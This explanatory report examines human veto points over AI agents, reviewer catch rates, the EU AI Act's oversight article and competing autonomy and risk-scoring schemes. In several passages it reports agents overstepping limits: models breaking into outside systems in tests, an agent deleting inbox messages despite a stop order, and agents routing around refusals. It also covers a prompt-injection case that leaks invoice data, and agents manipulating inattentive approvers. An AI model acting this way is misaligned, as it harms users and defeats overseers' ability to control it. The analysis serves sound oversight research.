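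Even a system with a short planning horizon and no goals beyond its current task has a reason to seek extra access or time whenever either would help with that task. The Claude models that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 did so during single test exercises. Long-term goals add to these reasons because they make it worthwhile to do preparation that takes longer to produce benefits.

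METR's number is very weak evidence about any of this. An eight-hour task requires some planning, because the agent has to put steps in a sensible order and remember what it has tried. But the agent is only working towards the end of the task, which is perhaps minutes away. A system could also have goals for the next decade and be a poor programmer. According to the list that Witkin quotes, METR's tasks involve no other autonomous agents, and few of them require using a limited resource sparingly. A model inclined to hoard resources or outmanoeuvre rivals would therefore have little opportunity to do so.

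METR's time horizon therefore measures capability, much as the C levels at ExxonMobil do. A long horizon is a reason to think a system could competently pursue a distant goal if it had one.

### Genies that work for years

Every model in METR's tests works as a genie, since it stops after a single task. The horizon measures how demanding a command the model can carry out, so even a horizon of a thousand hours wouldn't make it a sovereign.

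Bostrom's sovereign runs indefinitely and plans far ahead, but a system can do one without the other. A trading system that sells all its holdings before the market closes each evening may run for years while aiming only at each day's profit, so premise 1 applies to it much more strongly than premise 3.

Unlike METR's number, the genie label indicates that a system will stop and wait after each command, but not how long it will work before stopping. A genie told to "build a railway to the coast" might not need another command for ten years. A programmer using a weak coding agent has to divide a project into perhaps 50 commands, and sees the result of each before giving the next. A stronger agent can take the whole project as one command, which removes 49 of those pauses, even though both agents are genies.

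The pauses can also disappear without any change in the model. A short script can send an agent its next command whenever it finishes the last one, so the agent can work all night with nobody present when it stops between commands.

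## Where a person can stop a system

An agent that stops after every task gives people no protection if a script restarts it while they are asleep. A pause helps only if it is a veto point, a moment at which a person can prevent, halt or undo what a system does. Suppose that a charity wants an agent to email 5,000 donors about its new bank account. The charity's director could step in at six moments:

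| Moment | What a person can do | What the director might do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Keep the job away from the system | Ask a colleague to send the email instead |
| Approving a plan | Change the method before work starts | Notice that the agent intends to use last year's address list |
| Approving an action | Refuse one step | Spot a wrong digit in the account number and refuse to send |
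| Interrupting | Pause the work and redirect it | Stop the agent after 300 emails and correct the number |
| Shutting down | End everything the system is doing | Cut off the agent's access to the email account |
| Undoing afterwards | Repair the effects | Send a correction, though some donors may already have paid a stranger |

If the agent needs the director's approval before sending, no email goes out while she is on holiday, but if she can only interrupt it, all 5,000 go out unless she objects in time. Sheridan and Verplank's scale makes the same distinction between levels 5 and 6, but a single setting can move a system from one to the other. Cihon and colleagues describe an "always" setting in AutoGen that makes an agent ask for human input after every step. If the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent can continue after a delay even if nobody has responded. The researchers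 graded seven of their ten applications as never consulting the user.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that less supervision moves the work of verification to other times instead of removing it. Someone has to set limits beforehand, the system has to keep enough evidence for people to notice when it goes wrong, and someone has to check the result and repair any damage. A director who lets the agent send messages without approval therefore needs to write more careful instructions or deal with replies from confused donors afterwards.

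### What a real veto requires

A veto works only if the person notices that something needs a decision, understands it well enough to judge, has time to respond, has the authority to make the system comply, and does all this before the effect has happened. If each of these five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the veto would work in only about a third of cases.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case in which a user lacked the authority to stop an agent. A safety researcher told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. She had noticed and understood the problem, but her instruction was only text for the model to read, and no software enforced it.

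Even an enforced refusal may cover less than the person thinks, because it stops a particular command while the agent can still pursue the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents by design look for another route after a refusal. Someone who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may find that it has emptied the files one by one.

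Understanding can fail even when the person reads the request carefully. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

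When agents work faster than people can review, reviewers don't have time to check each request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. Reviewers keep approving requests without reading them, so the records look the same as they did when reviewers read each request.

### Reading the type labels as veto points

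An oracle leaves every action in the outside world to a person. If the charity's director asks an oracle to draft the email, she has to copy the text, choose the recipients and press send, and she can stop at any of these steps. But like the government that always obeys its adviser, she may never do so.

People may have a veto over a genie only when they give the command, because nothing in its definition provides for approval or interruption after that. Bostrom considered the ability to order a genie to stop a largely illusory advantage over a sovereign, because it works only if the failure is benign. If carrying out the original command has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore the order.

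A sovereign takes no further orders once it is running, so a person's main veto is the decision to launch it. A tool can be a route planner whose user makes every turn or a program that runs unattended, so the label doesn't specify where a person can stop it. The labels identify some veto points but leave out others, since a coding agent that asks permission 200 times and one that never asks are both genies.

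### The genie that previews its effects

Bostrom described a variant that he called a "genie-with-a-preview". Suppose that a health minister tells one to shorten hospital waiting times:

1. The minister gives the command.
2. The genie predicts the main effects: the average wait will fall from 18 weeks to 7, at a cost of £40 million.
3. The minister confirms or withdraws the command.
4. If the minister confirms, the genie carries it out and then waits.

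Until the minister confirms, the system is effectively an oracle. The minister could ask an oracle "What would happen if we did this?", get the same prediction, and then decide whether to go ahead.

The oracle and the genie differ once the minister agrees. With an oracle, people have to hire the staff and rearrange the appointments themselves, and they may discover a problem halfway through. With the genie, one confirmation covers everything. The genie can also act before anyone confirms, so the veto works only if it waits. An oracle's makers can box it, so the veto doesn't depend on its cooperation. Bostrom doubted that letting a system act directly was fast enough to justify losing this protection, when people could ask for a blueprint and follow it themselves.

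A blueprint can also reveal problems that a preview misses, and vice versa. If the genie plans to shorten the average wait by removing the sickest patients from the waiting list, the minister might spot this in a blueprint's steps but not in a preview that forecasts only averages. A blueprint, however, may contain steps whose results nobody can foresee, as in Armstrong's example of the plan without labels. The minister would do best to ask for both.

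Grace raises a deeper difficulty in *Superintelligence 15*. Suppose that the genie sincerely wants to please but has misunderstood what people value. The future is too big to describe in full, so the genie has to choose what to mention in its preview. If it knows that the minister would hate striking patients off the list, it won't propose that. If it has no idea that anyone would mind, it has no reason to mention it. The preview helps only when the genie suspects that something might bother people but isn't sure.

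This seems slightly too pessimistic. The minister can ask what will happen to the patients now on the list, and an honest genie will answer even if it doesn't see why the question matters, though the minister has to think of the question. Bostrom also noted that a sovereign could have a preview, so designers can add one to either type, and a scheme of separate grades could record this feature directly.

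### Why counting veto points misleads

The number of times a person can say no is a flawed measure of oversight. In an invented example, an agent takes 200 actions, 10 of them irreversible, and each action has a 1% chance of being an error. With no review, the expected number of irreversible errors is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

- If a tired reviewer has to approve all 200 actions and catches 30% of errors, 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 irreversible errors remain.
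- If an attentive reviewer approves only the 10 irreversible actions and catches 90% of errors, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 remain.

The first arrangement has 20 times as many veto points as the second but leaves seven times as many irreversible errors. It catches more errors among the 190 reversible actions, leaving 1.33 on average compared with 1.9 under the second. People can undo these remaining errors only if they find them.

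Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs approval only after trying several tools. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

Selective approval requires someone to first identify the 10 irreversible actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this as an open problem for agents whose user acts as approver, since it can be hard to tell reliably which actions are consequential. If m of the 10 are missed, they go ahead unchecked, and the expected number of irreversible errors is 0.01 + 0.009m. Selective approval therefore does better than requiring approval for every action as long as at least four of the 10 are identified.

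Existing software might meet that fairly low requirement. Yan tested a language model that sorts an agent's tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting things. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. If a program recognised irreversible actions equally well, the reviewer in the example would see about 16 requests instead of 200, and about 0.023 irreversible errors would remain.

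The calculation assumes that the missed actions are no more likely than the others to be errors. They may be more likely, because an agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy will treat deleting it as harmless and not ask for permission. Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which an attacker would use. In the invoice case, no list of dangerous actions would help, since sending a file to an auditor is normally fine. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone. This would help reviewers if the software has that information.

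### How much reviewers catch

The 30% and 90% in the example are invented, but several studies from 2026 have measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still let through 40.3% of those seven actions. Of these participants, 88% approved a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third let the assistant read private messages, and a fifth let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

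Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rules. People who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the rule-breaking requests. Those who also saw the user's rules and a full log approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same information plus a statement of its combined consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approved 24.2%. With 20 people in each group, this last improvement could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the last two groups each approved 7 of 30 rule-breaking requests.

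Better information takes longer to read. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the statement of consequences. At 33 seconds per action, a reviewer would need almost two hours for 200 actions but less than six minutes for 10.

That is a good reason to ask less often, but asking less often doesn't by itself make people more careful. In Yan's study, a second group saw only 10 requests because a model had already approved the other eight actions. The 10 included all seven overreaching actions, of which participants approved 46.1%. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 requests on average. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them, perhaps because writing the rules made them feel protected. These sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so they provide little evidence about fatigue after hundreds of requests.

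Reports from ordinary use are better evidence of fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, some of them to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt left out information users needed. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports can't show how often tired users approve something harmful, because people rarely report sessions that went well.

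People can also check an agent's work attentively and still miss the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and the instructions had warned that code could pass these checks and still be wrong. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the oversight worked.

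A visible failure may sharpen attention for a short time. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task the agent had obviously failed, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, a mostly reliable agent is hard to supervise because its failures are far apart.

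These results fit other evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. So a person who can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse will probably approve too often.

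Improving the display doesn't always fix this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface for checking an agent that uses a web browser. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

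Automatic blocking had a larger effect in Hossain and colleagues' separate software test, which involved no human reviewers. Without blocking, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 attacks. Blocking by a program that traced where each file's contents came from cut this to 6, but also stopped a few legitimate jobs. Human oversight may work similarly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which the choice of oversight strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they corrected them.

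Organisations can measure their reviewers' catch rates. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. A reviewer who misses 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 30%, the figure assumed in the example. The paper also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and not using reviewers who benefit when the output is approved.

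### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law treats oversight as something that a system's provider has to design for. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rule for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes remote biometric identification. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
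- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

The list covers most of the veto points, from declining to use the system to reversing what it produced. The phrase "in a safe state" matters because stopping a system halfway can itself do harm. For example, if the charity's director halts the agent after 300 emails, 300 donors will have a different account number from everyone else.

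Article 14 also covers what overseers must understand more fully than how much time they need. It doesn't specify how long an overseer must have for each decision, or what share of errors overseers must catch. Oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves room to require both. But under the current text, a provider could supply a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the overseer could still approve 200 requests an hour.

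The rule for biometric identification is stricter. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some policing, migration, border and asylum uses. If each person independently catches 90% of false matches, only 1% get past both, but if each catches 30%, 49% get past. More will get past if the two people tend to make the same mistakes, as they may well do when looking at the same pair of blurred photographs.

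### When the system knows more than the reviewer

A reviewer who knows less than the system can still be useful if checking the work is easier than doing it. A manager who couldn't have found the fault in a payroll program can see whether the part-time staff now get the right pay. Bostrom similarly suggested asking an untrustworthy oracle to point out a flaw in a proposed design in 20 words or less, then checking whether the flaw is real. Checking works less well when a proposal's results take years to appear or when the reviewer wouldn't recognise a bad result.

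In such cases, the veto is useful as a filter only if people refuse bad proposals more often than good ones. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did so even with the ordinary prompt, refusing 45% of the bad requests and about 8% of the good ones. But at those rates, if only one request in 1,000 were bad, people would refuse about 185 good requests for every bad one. That may be worthwhile if a bad request would wipe a hospital's records, but not if it would send a badly worded email. As the gap between the system's knowledge and people's grows, the two refusal rates may converge, and the veto would then block some actions without increasing the share of good ones among the rest.

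A system with more information than the person holding the veto can also influence that person. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that the system that acted may also write the explanation and validation that people use to judge the action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* asks how a misaligned agent might exploit inattentive users by gradually leading them to approve riskier actions. A second source of information, such as a log that the agent can't edit, protects against some of this only if the reviewer can understand it.

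People can use some vetoes with very little understanding of what they are stopping. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing any surgery, and a town can refuse a dam without checking the engineer's calculations. They may choose badly, but the decision stays with the people who have to live with it. This is a reason to keep a veto even if it rarely catches errors. It is also a reason to ask who holds the veto, because whoever can stop a powerful system can bargain over what it does.

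Keeping the veto can slow a system down. Grace notes that a daily check adds little delay, whereas requiring a person to understand every decision about how the system uses its resources would slow it down enormously. Well-supervised systems might then lose out to more autonomous ones, especially if the supervision exists mainly to prevent disasters that are unlikely in any given year, because the owner faces the delay every day but may never see the disaster it prevented.

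## Keeping the dimensions apart or adding them up

An owner who drops a daily check trades some oversight for speed. Comparing two systems involves similar trade-offs, because one may have closer supervision while the other can do less damage. Several authors doubt that one scale can describe these systems, although a single score would settle every such comparison.

*Active Inference* (2026) objects that linear levels put autonomy on one spectrum when it has several dimensions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, suggests describing agents along several dimensions instead of looking for one definition of "agent". In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung uses five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Dung doesn't assume that any two systems can be ranked by overall agency, since each may have more of it in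 some respects.

### Four characteristics of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human in between
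- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers, takes notes and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. Underspecification increases a lot, but directness of impact increases only a little, because somebody still has to read the resulting document before it affects much else.

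By contrast, a factory robot may weld car doors all day with nobody involved, but engineers have specified its movements. Chan and colleagues call such robots highly autonomous but not agentic. In their view, "autonomy" mostly means directness of impact, though it overlaps somewhat with the other three characteristics. A single autonomy scale could therefore put the robot above the program that writes reviews, although the robot is much easier for its owner to predict.

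### Four dimensions and four profiles

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* also has four dimensions. One is efficacy, which comes from the matrix of causal impact and environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the other three as follows, where the principal is whoever the system acts for:

| Grade | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
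| 1 | Does one task automatically, with direct oversight of the rest | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as one game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take over | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across different domains, such as language and logic |
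| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Covers most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague objectives | Covers all human cognitive tasks |

Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the system can pursue, not what the goal is. The paper suggests METR's task lengths as a rough measure of it.

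Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the dimensions separate because each bears on a different decision. Autonomy helps determine how closely people should monitor a system, and efficacy helps determine how strong its safety measures should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the system is doing what people want. Testers can compare a program's summary of a document with a human's, but a plan that balances several aims over a year is much harder to check. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough or the system needs rules that cover several.

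The paper gives four systems these profiles, to which the last column adds a plain sum:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo robotaxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves alone, while people start the games and deal with technical faults. That is a higher grade than ChatGPT-3.5 gets, although AlphaGo can only play Go. The autonomy grade depends on how much of its work a system does alone, regardless of how important the work is.

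System A *dominates* system B if A's grade is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Dominance ranks only three of the six pairs:

- Claude dominates AlphaGo, since they tie on autonomy and Claude is higher on the rest.
- Claude dominates ChatGPT-3.5, since they tie on generality and Claude is higher on the rest.
- Waymo dominates AlphaGo, since it is higher on all four dimensions.

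In the other pairs, each system rates higher on at least one dimension. AlphaGo rates higher than ChatGPT-3.5 only on autonomy, and ChatGPT-3.5 rates higher than Waymo only on generality. Waymo rates higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, Claude rates higher on generality, and they tie on goal complexity.

With equal weights, Waymo's sum is one point higher than Claude's. Waymo is one grade higher on autonomy and on efficacy, and Claude is one grade higher on generality, so Waymo has the higher weighted sum only if autonomy and efficacy together weigh more than generality. Someone who worries mainly about unforeseen uses might give generality three times the weight of each other dimension, which would give Claude 19 points and Waymo 18.

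Comparing systems by dominance avoids the choice of weights, but a system with higher grades isn't necessarily more dangerous. A robotaxi that can balance speed against safety has higher goal complexity than one that only tries to arrive quickly, yet most passengers would prefer the first.

### Why the grades don't add up

The sum would be unreliable even if everyone agreed on the weights, because the grades, like autonomy levels, are ordinal, meaning they only give a ranking. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a critique of risk assessment in computer security, shows this by replacing the numbers with letters. C is still clearly above B, but nobody knows what B times C would be.

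The choice of numbers can reverse a ranking. Suppose Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had numbered their generality grades 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, perhaps because they thought the step from related to unrelated tasks was especially large. The grades would have the same definitions and order, but Claude's sum would rise to 15 while Waymo's stayed at 14. The three dominance rankings stay the same under any renumbering that keeps the grades in order.

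Multiplying has the same problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) compares the two methods on the ratings in a car-safety standard and finds that multiplying produces more risk classes than adding. An ordinal scale gives no basis for choosing between the methods. The paper also points out that moving up one grade may mean slightly more risk on one scale and ten times as much on another, though each adds one point to the sum.

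### A regulator still has to decide

A regulator with one inspection team has to choose whether to inspect Waymo or Claude first, even if the two are incomparable. If it chooses Waymo, it has in effect put autonomy and physical impact above generality, whether or not anybody wrote down a weight. A published formula at least lets other people see that choice and object to it.

This is a good argument for combining grades when a resource such as inspectors' time is scarce. Many other decisions don't need an overall ranking. A regulator could require a stop button on every system with an autonomy grade of 4, and crash tests for every vehicle, without comparing a robotaxi with a language model.

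Keeping the dimensions separate may also leave fewer pairs of systems unranked than one would expect. If grades on different dimensions were independent and never tied, one of two systems would dominate the other with probability 2^(1−n) for n dimensions, which is 1 in 8 for four dimensions and 1 in 2,048 for twelve. In practice, the grades tend to rise together. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores seven typical kinds of company agents on twelve dimensions. One agent dominates the other in 12 of the 21 possible pairs, and the two agents have identical scores in one more.

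### Three rules from 2026

The TrustX framework scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reversibility, memory and the sensitivity of the data. It then uses the highest score and the average to assign the agent to a tier. Any score of 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, the high-risk tier, and so does L5 on the user-role scale of autonomy. Otherwise, an agent is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. Agents that score 1 on every dimension are in Tier 1.

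The highest score alone separates low risk from medium. The average is meant to help but can't, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and that score already takes the agent out of Tier 1. The framework's example of a decision-support agent averages only 1.42 but is in Tier 3 because it may handle regulated data, such as medical records.

Taking the highest score avoids arithmetic on ranks, but it assumes that a 3 is equally serious on every dimension. The rule gives AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 the same result when applied to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, because AlphaGo has a 3 for autonomy. The TrustX rubric gives a 3 to both long-term memory and irreversible actions, so a diary assistant that remembers last month's entries would be in the same tier as a surgical robot.

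The rule also puts over 99% of possible profiles in Tier 3, the top tier. Twelve dimensions with three scores each allow 3¹² = 531,441 profiles, of which one is in Tier 1 and at most 4,095 are in Tier 2. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these profiles, but four of the seven examples are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. The designers accept that this may look too restrictive, and mention voice technology in Britain's National Health Service as a useful product with high-risk features. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards.

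A single doubtful score can decide the tier. In the framework, transaction agents execute purchases and payments, and the rubric gives 3 for "full transaction execution authority". Yet the example transaction agent scores 1 for authority to act, the score for systems that only read or advise. It is in Tier 2, but a score of 3 would put it in Tier 3.

**The highest of four axes.** Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose tiers that determine who may use a system. Tier 1 is for learning and can be open to everyone, Tier 2 is for research and development by identified users, and Tier 3 is for vetted organisations. The tier is the highest that any of four axes indicates:

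T = max(capability, autonomy, domain consequence, usage and safety)

The autonomy scale runs from 0 to 4. A system at level 0 only responds to prompts. At level 3, it works for extended periods with authority over external actions, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 make a system more likely to be placed in Tier 3, even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2.

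Toh and Jain's reason is that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any misuse or malfunction, but taking a maximum doesn't capture that effect. A system already in Tier 3 for its capability stays there even if its autonomy rises from 0 to 4. The autonomy level is also hard to assign to a model that anyone can download. Toh and Jain point out that other people can build such a model into an agent with tools, so a cautious rater would have to use the highest level anyone could give it. They also acknowledge that restricting the best systems concentrates capability in fewer hands, which makes the question of who gains power more pressing.

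**Impact times autonomy.** Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, score agents in financial institutions with

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

where I is impact from 1 to 10, A is autonomy from 1 to 5, and T is a tool score with a maximum of 20. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, if it only reads internal data, and 5, if it does something irreversible such as a wire transfer.

The cap addresses a known weakness of sums. *Gotta Catch 'em All* (2023) warns that when the severity scores of software flaws are combined, many minor flaws can add up to a misleadingly high total. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that indexes documents, with an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools. A plain sum would give it 2 × 1 + 60 × 0.5 = 32, above the 29 for an agent that values collateral. With the cap and the weights, the indexing agent scores 9.2 and the collateral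 agent scores 15.8.

The three rules can disagree completely. Suppose that a bank's agent executes share trades, but only after a person approves each one:

| Rule | What decides the result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrustX | 3 for authority to execute transactions | Tier 3, the highest risk |
| Toh and Jain | Use in financial market operations | Tier 3, the most restricted access |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | 0.6 × (9 × 1) + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4, if impact is 9 and the agent has one irreversible tool | Tier 3, the lowest risk |

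All three call the agent "Tier 3", but Narayanan and Nagaraj number their tiers in the opposite order. Their formula gives the agent a low score because it multiplies impact by the agent's autonomy score, which is 1. Even the maximum tool score would raise the total only to 13.4, below the 15.2 needed for the middle tier.

Multiplying by the autonomy level can be justified, since expected harm falls when a reviewer is likely to stop a bad trade. But autonomy levels are ranks, not probabilities. Moving from level 5 to level 1 cuts the product by 80%, while the people in Yan's study who had to approve every action stopped only about 60% of the overreaching ones. A bank could instead measure how often its own reviewers catch bad trades and multiply by the probability that one gets through.

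### What a single score leaves out

Two very different systems can have the same total. OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, scores agents on ten factors, each 0, 0.5 or 1. According to Spektion's *AI Security*, the sum F determines how much an agent's design adds to the severity of a software flaw. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and nothing mitigates it, the score is

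b + (10 − b) × F/10

where b is the flaw's ordinary severity out of 10. Suppose that a chatbot scores 1 for using natural language, for drawing on a broad context, for unpredictable output and for opaque reasoning, and 0 for everything else. A second program scores 1 for acting without approval, for controlling powerful tools, for assuming users' identities and for modifying itself, and 0 for everything else. Both have F = 4, so a flaw with a severity of 6 becomes 7.6 in either. Yet someone who exploits the flaw in the second program may be able to act as any of its users.

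The choice of rule also affects what developers have an incentive to fix. TrustX's example of a physical agent scores 3 on four dimensions, including autonomy. If its developer adds a supervisor who can intervene, the autonomy score drops to 2 and the average falls from 1.92 to 1.83, but the agent stays in Tier 3. Under a rule based on the average, the developer would get some credit for this change, but would get the same credit for removing the agent's memory, even if the real danger was that the agent couldn't undo its actions.

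A profile keeps these differences, and four grades aren't too many for people to use. Weather forecasts, for example, list temperature, wind and rain separately. Twelve scores are harder to take in. Readers also need to know which scheme a grade comes from, because grades for the same system can differ between schemes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for both autonomy and efficacy. Dung holds that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it, and that a language model without tools lacks minimal efficacy because it only produces text.

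A label could give the tier and the dimension that decided it, and link to the full profile. "High risk: regulated data" and "high risk: irreversible actions" are short enough to remember. The first would lead a hospital to check who can read the agent's files, and the second what the agent can do before anyone stops it.

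## What measurements show about autonomy grades and risk

A label such as "high risk: irreversible actions" helps a hospital only if a second rater would give the same agent the same label and agents with that label do more harm than others. Researchers have measured agreement between raters on a small scale. Evidence about harm is harder to find, because it requires knowing what the agents did after they were graded.

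### Agreement between raters

Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the three researchers who graded the ten AutoGen applications agreed:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of pairs of ratings that match. Pₑ is the share that would match if the raters assigned grades at random, using each grade as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If raters agree on 90% of cases but would have agreed on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.5.

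| What the raters graded | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Orchestration: how freely the agents in an application interact | 0.67 |
| How often the application consults a person | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability: how much of the work people can see | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |
| All five together | 0.64 |

The researchers call the overall figure substantial agreement, though the five separate figures average only 0.54. Actions were hard to grade because developers can write their own tools or bring in other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an application can do. For observability, the raters struggled to distinguish developers' debugging logs from information that helps a user follow the work.

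Raters can agree most of the time and still have a kappa of 0.30. The final action grades split eight to two. If the individual raters used the grades in roughly those proportions, two of them would match by chance with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 would imply that about 78% of pairs matched. For observability, where the final grades split evenly, the same calculation gives about 74%. The sample is so small that one rater changing one grade could move the kappa for actions by about 0.2.

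The low kappa is still a problem for safety. A rater who gave every application the highest action grade would match the consensus eight times out of ten without reading any code. People need the grade to find the exceptions, the applications limited to preset tools. If an application wrongly gets the middle grade, its owner may check the listed tools and never inspect the sandbox.

Raters agree much more when they choose between only two levels of autonomy. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents into low autonomy, where a person is involved in each contribution the system makes, and high autonomy, where the system proceeds by itself between the points at which a person is involved. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and reached a kappa of 0.95. The team used only two levels because incident reports rarely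 record details such as approval requirements consistently.

However, raters can agree on a grade that doesn't fit its own definition. One of the paper's examples of high autonomy is a complaint that GitHub Copilot reproduces open-source code without attribution. But Copilot's suggestions are used only if a developer accepts them, which looks like low autonomy by the paper's definition. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places an agent that offers to complete lines of code at L1 on its user-role scale.

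### Converting one scale into another

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It included only agents that reached Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's third autonomy level, which the Index equates with L2 on the user-role scale.

The match is doubtful because a system at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's third level works alone except on critical decisions, so its user seems closer to a consultant or approver (L3 or L4) than a collaborator (L2). Feng helped write both the user-role scale and the Index, so unfamiliarity with the scale can't explain the choice. More likely, the two scales have no exact conversion, since one describes how much the system does and the other what the user does. Laws that set their thresholds at supposedly equivalent levels on the two scales could therefore cover different products.

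The Index assigns most products a range of levels:

| Product | User-role levels in the Index | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | L1–L4 | It resembles a simple chatbot in plan mode, but can take many steps without approval in automatic mode |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2–L4 | It can act on websites, but asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout |
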